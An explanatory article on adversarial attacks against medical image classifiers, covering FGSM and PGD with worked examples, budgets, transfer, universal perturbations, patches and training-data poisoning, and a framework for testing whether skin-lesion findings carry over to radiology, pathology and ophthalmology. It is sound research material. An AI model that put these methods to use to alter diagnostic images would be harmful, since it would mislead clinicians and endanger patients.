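# Do adversarial weaknesses of skin-lesion classifiers carry over to radiology, pathology and ophthalmology?

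## Medical image classifiers and adversarial perturbations

A medical image classifier is a program that takes an image of part of the body and returns a diagnosis, usually as a probability for each of a few conditions. An adversarial perturbation is a change to the image that is computed to make the classifier err but leaves the medical content intact. The altered image often looks identical to the original. A classifier may label a mole malignant in one picture and benign in the other, though a dermatologist would see the same mole in both. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) first described the effect in deep neural networks, using networks that recognised handwritten digits and everyday objects, and named the altered images "adversarial examples". *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues,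 2018) then produced the effect in classifiers of skin lesions, chest X-rays and photographs of the retina. Researchers are still studying it, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) deals with it in convolutional networks, which pass small filters across an image and which most medical experiments have used.

### The images

Dermatologists examine a suspicious mole through a dermoscope, a hand-held magnifier with its own light. A dermoscopic image is a colour photograph taken through this instrument, and a single lesion usually fills much of the frame. A classifier's usual task is to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from benign moles.

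Radiology uses several kinds of greyscale image. A chest X-ray is a flat projection in which the ribs, heart and lungs overlap. Many experiments use one public collection, which *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack* (2021) describes as containing 112,120 frontal X-rays from 30,805 patients, with labels for up to 14 chest diseases. Computed tomography (CT) combines X-ray measurements from many angles into a three-dimensional image, which radiologists read as a stack of slices. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) also produces slices, but from radio signals that the body emits in a strong magnetic field, so the brightness of a given tissue varies with the scanner's settings.

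Pathologists stain thin sections of tissue and examine them under a microscope. A digital scan of one of these histopathology slides can contain billions of pixels, far more than a network can process at once, so developers divide it into small square patches and classify each patch. PatchCamelyon, a widely used dataset, contains 327,680 patches from lymph nodes, each labelled by whether its centre contains tumour that has spread from the breast.

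The most common image in ophthalmology is the fundus photograph, a colour picture of the retina taken through the pupil. Many experiments use the same Kaggle collection of 88,702 fundus photographs, graded for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes. Optical coherence tomography (OCT) uses reflected light to produce a cross-section of the retina that shows its layers as greyscale bands.

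Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* that medical images differ from everyday photographs, and from one another, in intensity distribution and number of colour channels. They also note the area that determines the diagnosis often covers only a few pixels.

### Adapting an ImageNet network

A network receives an image as a grid of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, or 150,528 in all. The network multiplies and adds these numbers through many layers, using millions of adjustable weights, and outputs a score for each diagnosis.

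Few hospitals have enough labelled images to train so many weights from scratch, so developers usually begin with ImageNet pre-training. They take a network already trained to sort everyday photographs into a thousand categories and adapt it. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) give a typical recipe in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*. They took the ImageNet version of ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, and replaced its top layer, which held the everyday categories, with a new layer of 128 units and a final layer with one unit per diagnosis. They then trained the network on medical images for 300 passes through the data, using the same recipe for skin, chest and retina images.

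Training uses a loss, L, a number that is small when the network gives the correct diagnosis a high probability and large when the probability is low. A procedure called backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss, which is how fast the loss changes as each weight increases. Training repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

### FGSM and PGD

An attacker can run the same calculation with the roles exchanged, holding the weights fixed and changing the pixels so that the loss rises. Write x for the image, δ for the change to it, and g₁, g₂, … gₙ for the gradient of the loss with respect to each of the n pixel values. For a small change the loss is close to a straight-line approximation:

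L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Suppose that no pixel value may change by more than ε, the perturbation budget. Each term in the sum then reaches its maximum independently of the others. Where the gradient is positive the attacker adds ε, and where it is negative the attacker subtracts ε. The result is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived in this way:

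x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L)

Here ∇L is the list of gradients, and "sign" keeps only the plus or minus of each. The approximate loss rises by ε times the sum of the gradients' sizes, which is ε·m·n if their average size is m and the image has n pixel values. This expression is the core of Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of the weakness. The rise grows with n even though no pixel value changes by more than ε, so in a large image many tiny changes add up to a large change in the output.

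Three pixels with invented gradients are enough to follow one step. The intensities run from 0 to 255 and the budget is 3.

| | Pixel A | Pixel B | Pixel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original intensity | 120 | 254 | 40 |
| Gradient of the loss | +0.03 | +0.01 | −0.05 |
| After FGSM, ε = 3 | 123 | 255 | 37 |

The full step would take pixel B to 257, but an 8-bit image can't hold values above 255. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains that attackers clip such values to the valid range, so B stops at 255. The approximate loss rises by 3 × 0.03 for A, 1 × 0.01 for B and 3 × 0.05 for C, or 0.25 in total. FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient, so the gradient's size doesn't affect how far a pixel moves.

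FGSM treats the loss as a straight line across the whole budget, and in a deep network the loss curves. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that the method aims at speed and makes no attempt to find the smallest change that works. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several shorter steps of size α and computes the gradient afresh at each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(∇L(xₜ)))

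The symbol Π stands for projection, which moves any pixel value more than ε from its original back to the edge of the budget. With α = 2, the first step takes the three pixels to 122, 255 and 38. If the gradients there are +0.02, −0.04 and −0.06, the second step gives 124, 253 and 36. Pixels A and C are now 4 levels from their original values, so projection returns them to 123 and 37. Pixel B reverses direction because its gradient changed sign after the first step, a correction FGSM could not have made.

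Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested how well projected gradient descent (PGD) maximizes a classifier's loss. For each of several images, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points within the perturbation budget. The runs ended at many different perturbed images, but the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they granted that isolated perturbations with higher loss might exist. PGD has since served as a standard test. A common version in medical work runs 20 steps, often from a random starting point.

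### Budgets and their scales

The size of a perturbation budget depends on the intensity scale. An 8-bit image file stores each value as one of 256 grey levels, from 0 to 255, but software usually rescales these values before they enter the network, sometimes to between 0 and 1 and sometimes to between −1 and 1. A budget of 0.02 is 2% of the range on the 0 to 1 scale, or 5.1 grey levels, but 1% on the −1 to 1 scale, or about 2.6 grey levels, because that range is twice as wide.

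Comparing perturbation limits across experiments requires knowing the intensity scale. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, a study of retinal, chest and lymph-node images, state that their limit of 0.02 applies to intensities from −1 to 1. Finlayson and colleagues also used 0.02 but gave no scale in their methods. Ma and colleagues fed their networks intensities from −1 to 1 but wrote their limits as fractions of 255, which could refer to that range or to a range from 0 to 1. Outside medicine, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, used pixel values with a maximum of about 250.

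| Experiment | Budget as published | Scale | Grey levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues, handwritten digits | 0.25 | 0 to 1 | 64 |
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, everyday photographs | 10 | 0 to 255 | 10 |
| Finlayson and colleagues, three specialties | 0.02 | not given | 2.6 or 5.1 |
| Bortsova and colleagues, three specialties | 0.02 | −1 to 1 | 2.6 |
| Ma and colleagues, three specialties | 1/255 | −1 to 1 or 0 to 1 | 0.5 or 1 |

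A change of less than half a grey level vanishes when software rounds the image to 8 bits, so such an attack works only if the attacker can pass unrounded numbers straight to the network. CT scanners record many more than 256 levels, and software maps a chosen part of them onto the screen. A change of one per cent of the displayed range can therefore correspond to quite different changes in measured density, depending on the part chosen.

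Perturbations with the same budget can also be more visible in some image types than in others. Bortsova and colleagues tried budgets from 0.01 to 0.06 and compared original and altered images side by side. At 0.02, the perturbation was already visible, though subtle, on chest X-rays but almost imperceptible on fundus photographs and histopathology patches. The lead researchers judged visibility themselves on a subset of the images, but a computed measure of structural similarity also differed between image types.

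### What the attacker knows

FGSM and PGD both need the gradient, and computing it exactly requires the weights of the target model (the model under attack). The attacker has full access to those weights in a white-box attack and no access in a black-box attack. NIST, the US standards institute, publishes a taxonomy of attacks. That taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes the two within a wider class of "evasion attacks", which alter a model's input but not its training.

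Black-box attacks usually rely on a surrogate model, a stand-in whose weights the attacker has. The attacker computes a perturbation on the surrogate and submits the altered image to the target, hoping that both will err. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports attacks using surrogates built with only 800 queries to each of two commercial services. Amazon's classifier erred on 96.19% of the altered inputs and Google's on 88.94%. Other black-box attacks never query the target.

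The term "black-box" therefore covers attackers who know very different amounts about the target. Finlayson and colleagues trained their surrogate independently but gave it the same architecture as the target. An attacker who faces a hospital's private system may know neither the architecture nor the training images, so Bortsova and colleagues varied both.

Attacks also differ in whether each image needs its own perturbation. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that causes errors when added to many different images. Once it has been computed, attacking a new image only requires adding the pattern to it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built theirs by going through training images one at a time. Whenever the current pattern failed to change an image's label, they found the smallest extra change that did, added it to the pattern and projected the sum back into the budget. With a budget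 of 10 on pixel values from 0 to 255, the patterns changed the labels of 78% to 94% of 50,000 photographs not used to compute them, depending on the network.

An adversarial patch is a small, conspicuous design that replaces part of an image. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, optimised one over many images, positions, sizes and rotations so that it would work wherever it was placed. A network that had recognised a banana on a table with 97% confidence classified the scene as a toaster with 99% confidence after they put a printed sticker beside the fruit. A patch is limited by its area rather than by how much it changes grey levels. On a medical image its position matters too, because a patch that covers the lesion removes the evidence for the diagnosis.

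### Robust accuracy and AUC

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Mądry and colleagues used adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed images so that it resists them, and tested the network on small colour photographs. Its accuracy was 46% against the strongest white-box attack they tried and 64% against black-box attacks. Any such figure is an upper bound, because a stronger attack within the same budget may exist.

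Accuracy can mislead when one diagnosis is rare. If 95 of 100 patients are healthy, a program that always answers "healthy" is 95% accurate but misses every diseased patient. Medical researchers therefore also report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a model scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. If two diseased images score 0.9 and 0.4 and two healthy ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the diseased image scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

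Under attack, a classifier's AUC can fall well below 0.5. An AUC of 0 means that every diseased image scores lower than every healthy one. Reversing the model's outputs would not fix the model, because the attacker alters each image to move its score away from the correct label, and the model still ranks unaltered images as well as before.

### Noise and forgery

Random noise does far less harm than an adversarial perturbation of the same size. In the straight-line approximation, noise raises the loss at some pixels and lowers it at others, and Goodfellow and colleagues observe that the expected total is zero. If the three pixels above had moved by +3, −3 and +3, the loss would have fallen by 0.09. Because the effects partly cancel, the change in loss typically grows only with the square root of the number of pixel values. For 150,528 values with gradients of equal size, choosing every sign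 correctly moves the approximate loss about 388 times as far as random signs typically do.

Experiments show that the effect of a perturbation depends on how its values are arranged, not only on their size. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits whose intensities ranged from 0 to 1. The digits became hardly readable, yet a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. Bortsova and colleagues used a stricter control on medical images. They shuffled the values of each finished perturbation among the pixels, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement. On lymph-node patches, PGD perturbations computed on a surrogate, with a budget of 0.02 on intensities from −1 to 1, lowered the AUC from 0.87 to 0.56, while the shuffled versions left it at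 0.87. This control is worth running every time, because on fundus photographs even shuffled FGSM perturbations with a budget of 0.06 lowered the AUC from 0.86 to 0.73.

The arrangement of a perturbation may even carry visible content. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the perturbations that several networks produced for the same image. Averaging cancelled the parts specific to each network and revealed recognisable shapes, including a frog.

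An adversarial perturbation leaves the signs of disease in an image intact, so any resulting error is the classifier's alone. Software can also paint a tumour into a healthy scan or remove one from a diseased scan, but a classifier that then changes its answer is correct about the altered image, and a radiologist would be deceived too. Bortsova and colleagues consider adversarial perturbations the more likely threat because forged anatomy is hard to make realistic and hard to control, whereas a small enough perturbation is guaranteed to leave the image looking genuine. A fraudster could also submit another patient's scan. Finlayson and colleagues note that retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so a check against the patient's earlier images could expose the swap, but a perturbed image of the right patient would pass.

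## What has been found in skin-lesion classifiers

Gerhart and Iyangar (2025), in *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems*, attacked and defended a skin-lesion classifier. They cautioned that their results may not generalise to radiology, pathology or ophthalmology, and called for further research on radiological scans and histopathology slides. Allyn, Allou and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial attack on deep learning-based dermatoscopic image recognition systems*, experimented only on skin images but suggested that all deep learning in healthcare is vulnerable, including programs that guide the treatment of sepsis. Neither team tested another specialty, and they measured different weaknesses in skin-lesion classifiers.

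### Poisoned training images

Gerhart and Iyangar took their images from the ISIC 2020 collection of more than 33,000 dermoscopic images. They trained a ResNet-50 to sort lesions into five classes, none of which is melanoma: two kinds of benign mole, squamous cell carcinoma, pigmented benign keratosis, and a class labeled only "Target_Benign".

The Nightshade attack alters the images a network learns from. Its developers designed it for use against programs that generate pictures from text. The altered pictures look normal, but a program trained on them learns a false association and might draw a handbag when a user asks for a cow. In a hospital, an attacker would add such images to the training set, and the trained network would misclassify some lesions. This method, called data poisoning, requires access to the training data but not to the working classifier, whereas an adversarial perturbation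 alters only the image awaiting diagnosis.

Gerhart and Iyangar state that the attack significantly reduced accuracy, but they report no accuracy figure for the network before or after poisoning. Their charts show the effect on each class's precision (the share of positive diagnoses that are correct), recall (the share of true cases that the network finds) and F1, which combines the two.

They give figures for three defences, mostly against attacks on trained networks with methods such as FGSM and PGD. The first is adversarial training. The second is defensive distillation, which makes the original network's probabilities less extreme and trains a new network on them. This should make the output less sensitive to small changes in the image. The third is a hybrid that combines adversarial training with JPEG compression, a median filter and a step that removes noise from the network's internal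 features.

| Defence | Reported effect on attacks | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Success rate 58% lower | Accuracy on unaltered images down 12%; training takes 1.8 times as long |
| Defensive distillation | Success rate 38% lower | Each diagnosis takes 15% longer |
| Hybrid | 72% of altered images blocked | Accuracy on unaltered images down 3% |

These percentages are hard to interpret without the attack's success rate before the defence, which Gerhart and Iyangar do not report. A 58% reduction would lower a success rate of 90% to 38%, and one of 50% to 21%. They also don't report the perturbation budget or whether the attacker took the hybrid defence's filters into account. It is also unclear how much accuracy the hybrid loses. They write that it preserved 89% of the original accuracy, a drop of 3%, but preserving 89% would mean a drop of 11%. The two figures are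 consistent only if 89% was the accuracy itself and the undefended network scored 92%.

The experiment therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that poisoned images can damage a skin classifier during training. The older experiments give a fuller account of adversarial perturbations of skin images.

### Perturbations computed on dermoscopic images

Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizability vs. Robustness*, tested whether networks that score equally well on ordinary test images also withstand attack equally well. They adapted three ImageNet networks to Dermofit, a library of 1,300 dermoscopic images in ten classes, using half of the images for training and half for testing. Two of the networks, Inception v3 and Inception v4, have more than 100 layers each, and the third, MobileNet, is compact.

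Paschali and colleagues used three attacks, FGSM, DeepFool and the saliency map attack. All were black-box, with perturbations computed on independently trained surrogate models. DeepFool moves an image step by step towards the nearest boundary with another class, to find a small change that is just enough to cross it. The saliency map attack estimates how strongly each pixel influences the output and alters the most influential ones. As a control, they added random noise that reduced the images' structural similarity to the originals as much as the attacks did.

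| Network | Unaltered images | Random noise | Average of all attacks | FGSM alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 71.0% | 69.3% | 64.1% | 44.9–56.7% |
| Inception v4 | 81.0% | 76.1% | 63.3% | 41.1–45.1% |
| MobileNet | 80.0% | 64.7% | 56.4% | 21.3–33.5% |

The ranges in the last column come from using each of the three architectures as the surrogate. Every network was least accurate when the surrogate shared its architecture. Inception v4 and MobileNet were almost equally accurate on unaltered images, but under FGSM Inception v4's accuracy stayed above 40% while MobileNet's fell to between about 20% and 33%. Paschali and colleagues concluded that ordinary test accuracy is a poor guide to robustness.

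The three methods differed in effect more than the averages suggest. MobileNet was between 66% and 74% accurate on images perturbed by DeepFool and the saliency map attack, compared with 64.7% under random noise, probably because a change just large enough to cross one network's decision boundary often doesn't cross another's. Only FGSM lowered MobileNet's accuracy more than noise did. The contrast between FGSM and noise was clearer when Paschali and colleagues plotted Inception v3's internal features. The noisy images lay close to the originals, while the FGSM images had moved towards other classes.

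The same team also attacked networks that outline structures in brain MRI. They chose a false outline, such as one that erased every structure, and adjusted the image until the network drew it. They used 27 scans, about a fifth of them for testing, and measured success with the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the network's outline and the correct one, divided by the sum of the two areas. A perfect outline scores 1.

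| Network | Unaltered scans | Random noise | Average of all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegNet | 0.842 | 0.595 | 0.470 |
| U-Net | 0.862 | 0.759 | 0.453 |
| DenseNet | 0.861 | 0.848 | 0.667 |

This was early evidence from outside dermatology, but it came from only five or six test scans, and the task was drawing an outline rather than making a diagnosis. The changes to the scans may also not have been very small. Paschali and colleagues report a mean squared difference of 0.002 to 0.004 between original and altered scans. If intensities ran from 0 to 1, as in their general definition of the attack, the typical change was 11 to 16 grey levels out of 255. Bortsova and colleagues allowed changes of at most 2.6 grey levels.

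Allyn and colleagues used HAM10000, a collection of 10,015 dermoscopic images in seven categories. They took a DenseNet-201 pretrained on ImageNet, trained it on 80% of the images and kept 2,003 for testing. They then trained a second network to generate a perturbation tailored to each image, rather than running FGSM or PGD on each one. Its training rewarded small perturbations that made the classifier label the image "melanocytic nevus" (an ordinary mole).

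After the attack, the classifier labelled all 2,003 altered images as moles. Its accuracy fell only from 84% to 67% because 67% of the test images were moles. Recall rose from 94% to 100% for moles, but fell from 58% to zero for melanoma and was also zero for the other five categories. The same kind of attack might have lowered overall accuracy much further with a different goal, such as pushing every image away from its correct category. Robust accuracy therefore depends on the attacker's goal as well as the budget.

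Allyn and colleagues also tested whether people could see the changes, because earlier medical studies had called their perturbations imperceptible without checking this with observers. Two observers judged 50 randomly chosen images. They recognised 58.3% of the altered images as altered and 42.5% of the unaltered ones as unaltered. These percentages add up to 100.8, and guessing would give a total of about 100. The observers also agreed with each other less often than expected by chance. The test was small and used images of only 256 by 256 pixels, but it found no evidence that the observers could tell the difference. The project required less than five hours of human labour and one consumer graphics card.

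Allyn and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier in that experiment was mediocre, and all these networks are now old, but newer ones are vulnerable too. Moniak and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2025) found in *Impact of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Skin Imaging* that three black-box attacks reliably degraded current convolutional networks. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, from December 2025, compares five architectures on ISIC images under AutoAttack, a standard battery of strong attacks. All five were highly vulnerable after ordinary training. Adversarial training helped some much more than others, and it helped ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional design, the most. Finlayson, Ma and their colleagues also included skin in their experiments on several specialties, with similar results.

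### Rotation, colour and cameras

Skin-lesion classifiers also make errors without a computed attack. Du-Harpur and colleagues adapted Inception v3 to tell melanomas from benign moles and attacked it first with FGSM. They then tried two simpler changes, adjusting the image's colour balance and rotating it, and both caused misclassifications. According to Healio's *Researchers find flaws in convolutional neural networks for melanoma diagnosis* (2020), they saw similar weaknesses after retraining the model on different data. Accuracy also varied between pictures taken with an iPhone, a Samsung device and a digital camera, which they attributed partly to colour balance. Such a comparison isolates the effect of the camera only if every device photographs the same lesions.

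*Robustness of convolutional neural networks in recognition of pigmented skin lesions* (2021) reports the same kind of problem in three networks. Differences in how an image was taken that people would hardly notice affected the networks' answers, and three remedies reduced the effect without removing it. In their review *Skin Cancer Classification With Deep Learning* (2022), Wu, Chen and colleagues also describe skin classifiers as highly sensitive to the camera and note that lighting and angle can distort a diagnosis made from an ordinary photograph.

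Researchers often use one name for errors caused by ordinary image changes and errors caused by computed perturbations. Du-Harpur and colleagues called their rotations and colour changes "adversarial attacks". Allyn and colleagues, discussing their own computed perturbations, cite as related evidence an experiment that only changed the zoom, brightness, contrast or rotation of skin images. A network can have either weakness without the other, so each needs separate evidence.

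A network that withstands small pixel perturbations may still fail when the image shifts. Suppose four pixels in a row at the edge of a mole have intensities of 200, 200, 40 and 40, running from pale skin into the dark lesion. If the image shifts one pixel to the right, they become 200, 200, 200 and 40. The third pixel has changed by 160 grey levels, although the mole looks the same. Robustness to every perturbation of up to 3 grey levels per pixel does not cover a change this large. Similarly, a network that copes with rotation may still fail under FGSM. Rotation, horizontal and vertical shifts, zoom and brightness are set by only five numbers, whereas an attacker can change each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image separately. Almost none of the perturbations an attacker could compute resemble a rotation or a change in brightness.

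*A Rotation and a Translation Suffice*, a study of general image classifiers, reports that rotations and shifts significantly reduced accuracy even in networks that resisted pixel-by-pixel perturbations. There is less direct evidence that networks that handle rotation well remain vulnerable to computed perturbations. Allyn and colleagues trained their skin classifier on rotated and cropped copies of the images, and Paschali and colleagues used similar copies, yet computed perturbations still fooled the networks. Neither team measured how well its networks handled rotation.

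Ordinary changes and attacks also need different measures. A clinic needs to know how often ordinary changes cause errors in the pictures its staff actually take, whereas an attack is measured by whether any change within the budget causes an error. Du-Harpur's rotations fall between the two when someone picks the angle because it fools the network. Suppose a network misjudges a certain lesion at 5% of angles. A nurse who takes one picture at a random angle has a 5% chance of getting a wrong answer. An attacker who tries 20 random angles has a 64% chance of finding at least one that fools the network, without knowing any of its weights. Only the 5% figure estimates how often a patient would receive a wrong diagnosis by accident.

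Du-Harpur and colleagues recommended standardising how clinics take images, which should reduce errors due to cameras and lighting but wouldn't stop an attacker who alters the file afterwards. They also urged researchers to check other uses of AI in medical imaging for similar weaknesses, but some of the ordinary changes they tested have no clear equivalent there. A mole has no top or bottom, so a dermatologist may photograph it at any angle, whereas radiographers take chest X-rays in a standard orientation. Changes in colour balance also don't apply to greyscale scans.

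### Lesions and skin types missing from the data

Experiments on skin lesions cover only part of dermatology. HAM10000 contains only pigmented lesions, in seven categories: moles, melanoma, basal cell carcinoma, actinic keratoses, benign keratoses, dermatofibroma and vascular lesions. It has no category for invasive squamous cell carcinoma, infections or inflammatory diseases such as eczema. All its images come from a university department in Vienna and a skin cancer practice in Queensland. Other public collections are narrower. Wu and colleagues list PH2, with 200 images of melanomas and two kinds of mole, and MED-NODE, with 170 images of melanomas and moles.

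The largest gap in patient coverage is for people with dark skin. Researchers train classifiers mainly on images from the lighter end of the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists commonly use and which runs from type I (palest) to type VI (darkest). *DDI-COCO* (2024) describes Diverse Dermatology Images as the only collection of clinical photographs that covers diverse skin tones and diseases and has both dermatologists' annotations and diagnoses confirmed by laboratory examination of tissue. *AI in Dermato-Oncology* (2026), which studied how misleading text affects programs that read images and text together, still had no images of skin types V and VI.

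Paschali, Allyn and their colleagues report no results by skin tone. Gerhart and Iyangar warn that attacks especially threaten underserved populations, and say they paid special attention to skin tone when preparing their data. But they don't report separate results for darker skin. So even within dermatology, these experiments don't show whether attacks succeed as often on dark skin as on pale skin.

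## Five claims that "carries over" can express

Gerhart and Iyangar caution that their results on skin lesions "may not generalize" to other fields, but they don't say in which sense. An attack that badly degrades a skin-lesion classifier might degrade a chest X-ray classifier as much, less, or not at all until the attacker recomputes it for the new model. A defence might work in one field and fail in the other. These are separate claims, and the same experiment can support one and refute another.

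| Claim | Meaning | Supporting observation | Refuting observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrence | The same attack method, recomputed for a model in another specialty, succeeds there | The attack causes many more errors than shuffled copies of its own perturbations | A properly working attack causes no more errors than the shuffled copies |
| Similar severity | At a matched budget, robust accuracy differs between specialties by less than a stated margin | The difference stays within the margin | The difference exceeds the margin |
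| Perturbation transfer | A perturbation computed on a skin model causes errors in an X-ray, slide or retina model | The perturbation, not recomputed, causes many more errors than shuffled copies | It causes no more errors than shuffled copies |
| Shared cause | The same property of models or data produces the weakness in both specialties | Changing that property alters robust accuracy in both | Changing it alters robust accuracy in only one |
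| Defence transfer | What protects a skin model also protects models in other specialties | The defence raises robust accuracy in both, even when the attacker knows about it | It raises robust accuracy only for skin |

### Recurrence, severity and transfer in notation

Write fₛ for a skin-lesion classifier, fᵣ for one in radiology, fₚ for one in pathology and fₒ for one in ophthalmology, with fₖ standing for any of the last three. Let x be an image with correct diagnosis y, and let A(g, x, ε) be the altered image that attack A produces from x using the weights of model g and a budget of ε. Two quantities are enough to state the claims:

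R(f, ε) = share of all images for which f(A(f, x, ε)) = y

S(g → f, ε) = share of images with f(A(g, x, ε)) ≠ y, among those with f(x) = y

R is robust accuracy, and S is the success rate of an attack computed on g and applied to f. Let N(g → f, ε) be the success rate that remains after shuffling the values of each perturbation among the pixels. The researchers choose two margins, m and d, before the experiment. The claims are then:

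- Recurrence: S(fₖ → fₖ, ε) − N(fₖ → fₖ, ε) ≥ m
- Similar severity: |R(fₛ, ε) − R(fₖ, ε)| < d
- Perturbation transfer: S(fₛ → fₖ, ε) − N(fₛ → fₖ, ε) ≥ m

Suppose an X-ray classifier diagnoses 90 of 100 images correctly. An attack recomputed for it makes it misdiagnose 72 of those 90, a success rate of 80%, and shuffled copies of the perturbations make it misdiagnose 9, or 10%. Perturbations computed on a skin model make it misdiagnose 18, or 20%, and their shuffled copies again 9. If m is 20 percentage points, recurrence holds because the difference is 70 points, and perturbation transfer fails because the difference is 10. If the 10 images that the classifier already got wrong stay wrong, its robust accuracy under the recomputed attack is 18%. A skin classifier with a robust accuracy of 5% would count as similarly weak if d were 15 points, but not if d were 10.

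Published success rates don't all count the same images. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than a hundred attacks, uses a formula that counts every altered image the target misclassifies. Under that formula, a useless attack would have a 20% success rate against a model that already misclassifies 20% of unaltered images. *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification* (Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto, 2021) counts every image whose label changes, including images the model already had wrong. *TRS* (2021) uses a stricter definition that requires both the surrogate and the target to classify the unaltered image correctly.

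The stricter definition can't apply between specialties, because a skin classifier has no correct answer for a chest X-ray. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (Katzir and Elovici, 2021) also defines "targeted" transfer, in which both models give the altered image the same wrong label. That makes little sense when one model chooses between kinds of mole and the other between lung diseases. The only workable test between specialties is whether the target model classifies the original image correctly and the altered image incorrectly.

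An attacker can still use a skin model to compute a perturbation for an X-ray in two ways. The attacker can feed the X-ray to the skin model, which will output some skin diagnosis, and alter the image to push the model away from that diagnosis. Or the attacker can compute a universal perturbation from skin images, resize it, convert it to greyscale and add it to the X-ray. Neither method uses the X-ray model's weights. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) also requires that the attacker send no queries to the target while computing the perturbation. Otherwise the target's outputs could shape the perturbation, and its success would not show that a skin model alone was enough.

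A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the attack may have been poor. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists signs that a network only appears robust because its gradients are not useful to the attacker. These signs include single-step attacks doing better than iterative ones, black-box attacks doing better than white-box ones, and attacks with an unlimited budget failing to reach a 100% error rate. If FGSM failed on a slide classifier that showed these signs, recurrence would be false for FGSM, but the classifier might still be easy to fool with another method.

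### Naming a cause and testing a defence

To be useful, a claim of shared cause must specify a cause that researchers can vary, such as ImageNet pre-training or the number of training images, and state how varying it will change robust accuracy in each specialty. The way a network adds up thousands of small changes in its input is too general a cause, because all neural networks share it.

Similar adversarial weaknesses can have different causes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) attributes adversarial examples to brittle features, which are patterns that help predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse. These features belong to the data, so different networks trained on the same kind of data tend to learn them. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that result from flaws in the classifier and don't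 reflect anything in the data. A skin-lesion classifier could fail for the first reason and a pathology classifier for the second, even if both had the same robust accuracy.

Defence transfer can mean repeating a procedure, such as adversarial training from scratch on chest X-rays, or reusing a defended model, such as training only a new final layer for X-rays on the features of a defended skin network. Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, tested the reuse of features outside medicine and found that new classifiers built on a robust network's features inherited its robustness. Success with one method doesn't guarantee success with the other. If fₖ* is the defended model, the gain to compare is R(fₖ*, ε) − R(fₖ, ε). The test needs an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence, because a defence that only hides gradients would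 otherwise appear to work in every specialty.

### Which claims follow from which

Perturbation transfer implies that the target is vulnerable to an attacker with full access. If a perturbation computed on a skin model makes 40% of an X-ray classifier's correct diagnoses wrong, an attacker who knows the classifier's weights can do at least as well by using the same perturbation. A particular method, such as PGD, might still fail when recomputed on the X-ray classifier, because the classifier's gradients might be masked.

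The reverse does not hold, because two models can both be vulnerable to adversarial examples without being fooled by the same ones. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) tested whether adversarial examples always transfer between two models that are accurate but not robust. They trained a linear model and a quadratic one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them. They then altered two central pixels in every image, giving them opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7. A linear model can't use this clue, because neither pixel predicts the digit on its own, but a quadratic model can multiply the two values. After retraining, ordinary gradient perturbations fooled only the linear model, and changing the signs of the two pixels fooled only the quadratic one. Since two models trained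 for the same task can have separate weaknesses, so can a skin classifier and a slide classifier, which are trained for different tasks.

Transfer is often poor even without such a contrived clue. Wang and colleagues computed perturbations of up to 16 grey levels out of 255 on a ResNet-50 for 1,000 everyday photographs. An iterative form of FGSM fooled the ResNet-50 on 99.6% of the images but a vision transformer, which has a different design, on only 7.5%. Single-step FGSM fooled the ResNet-50 on only 49.2% but the transformer on 11.9%. The best method for testing recurrence may therefore be poorly suited to testing transfer.

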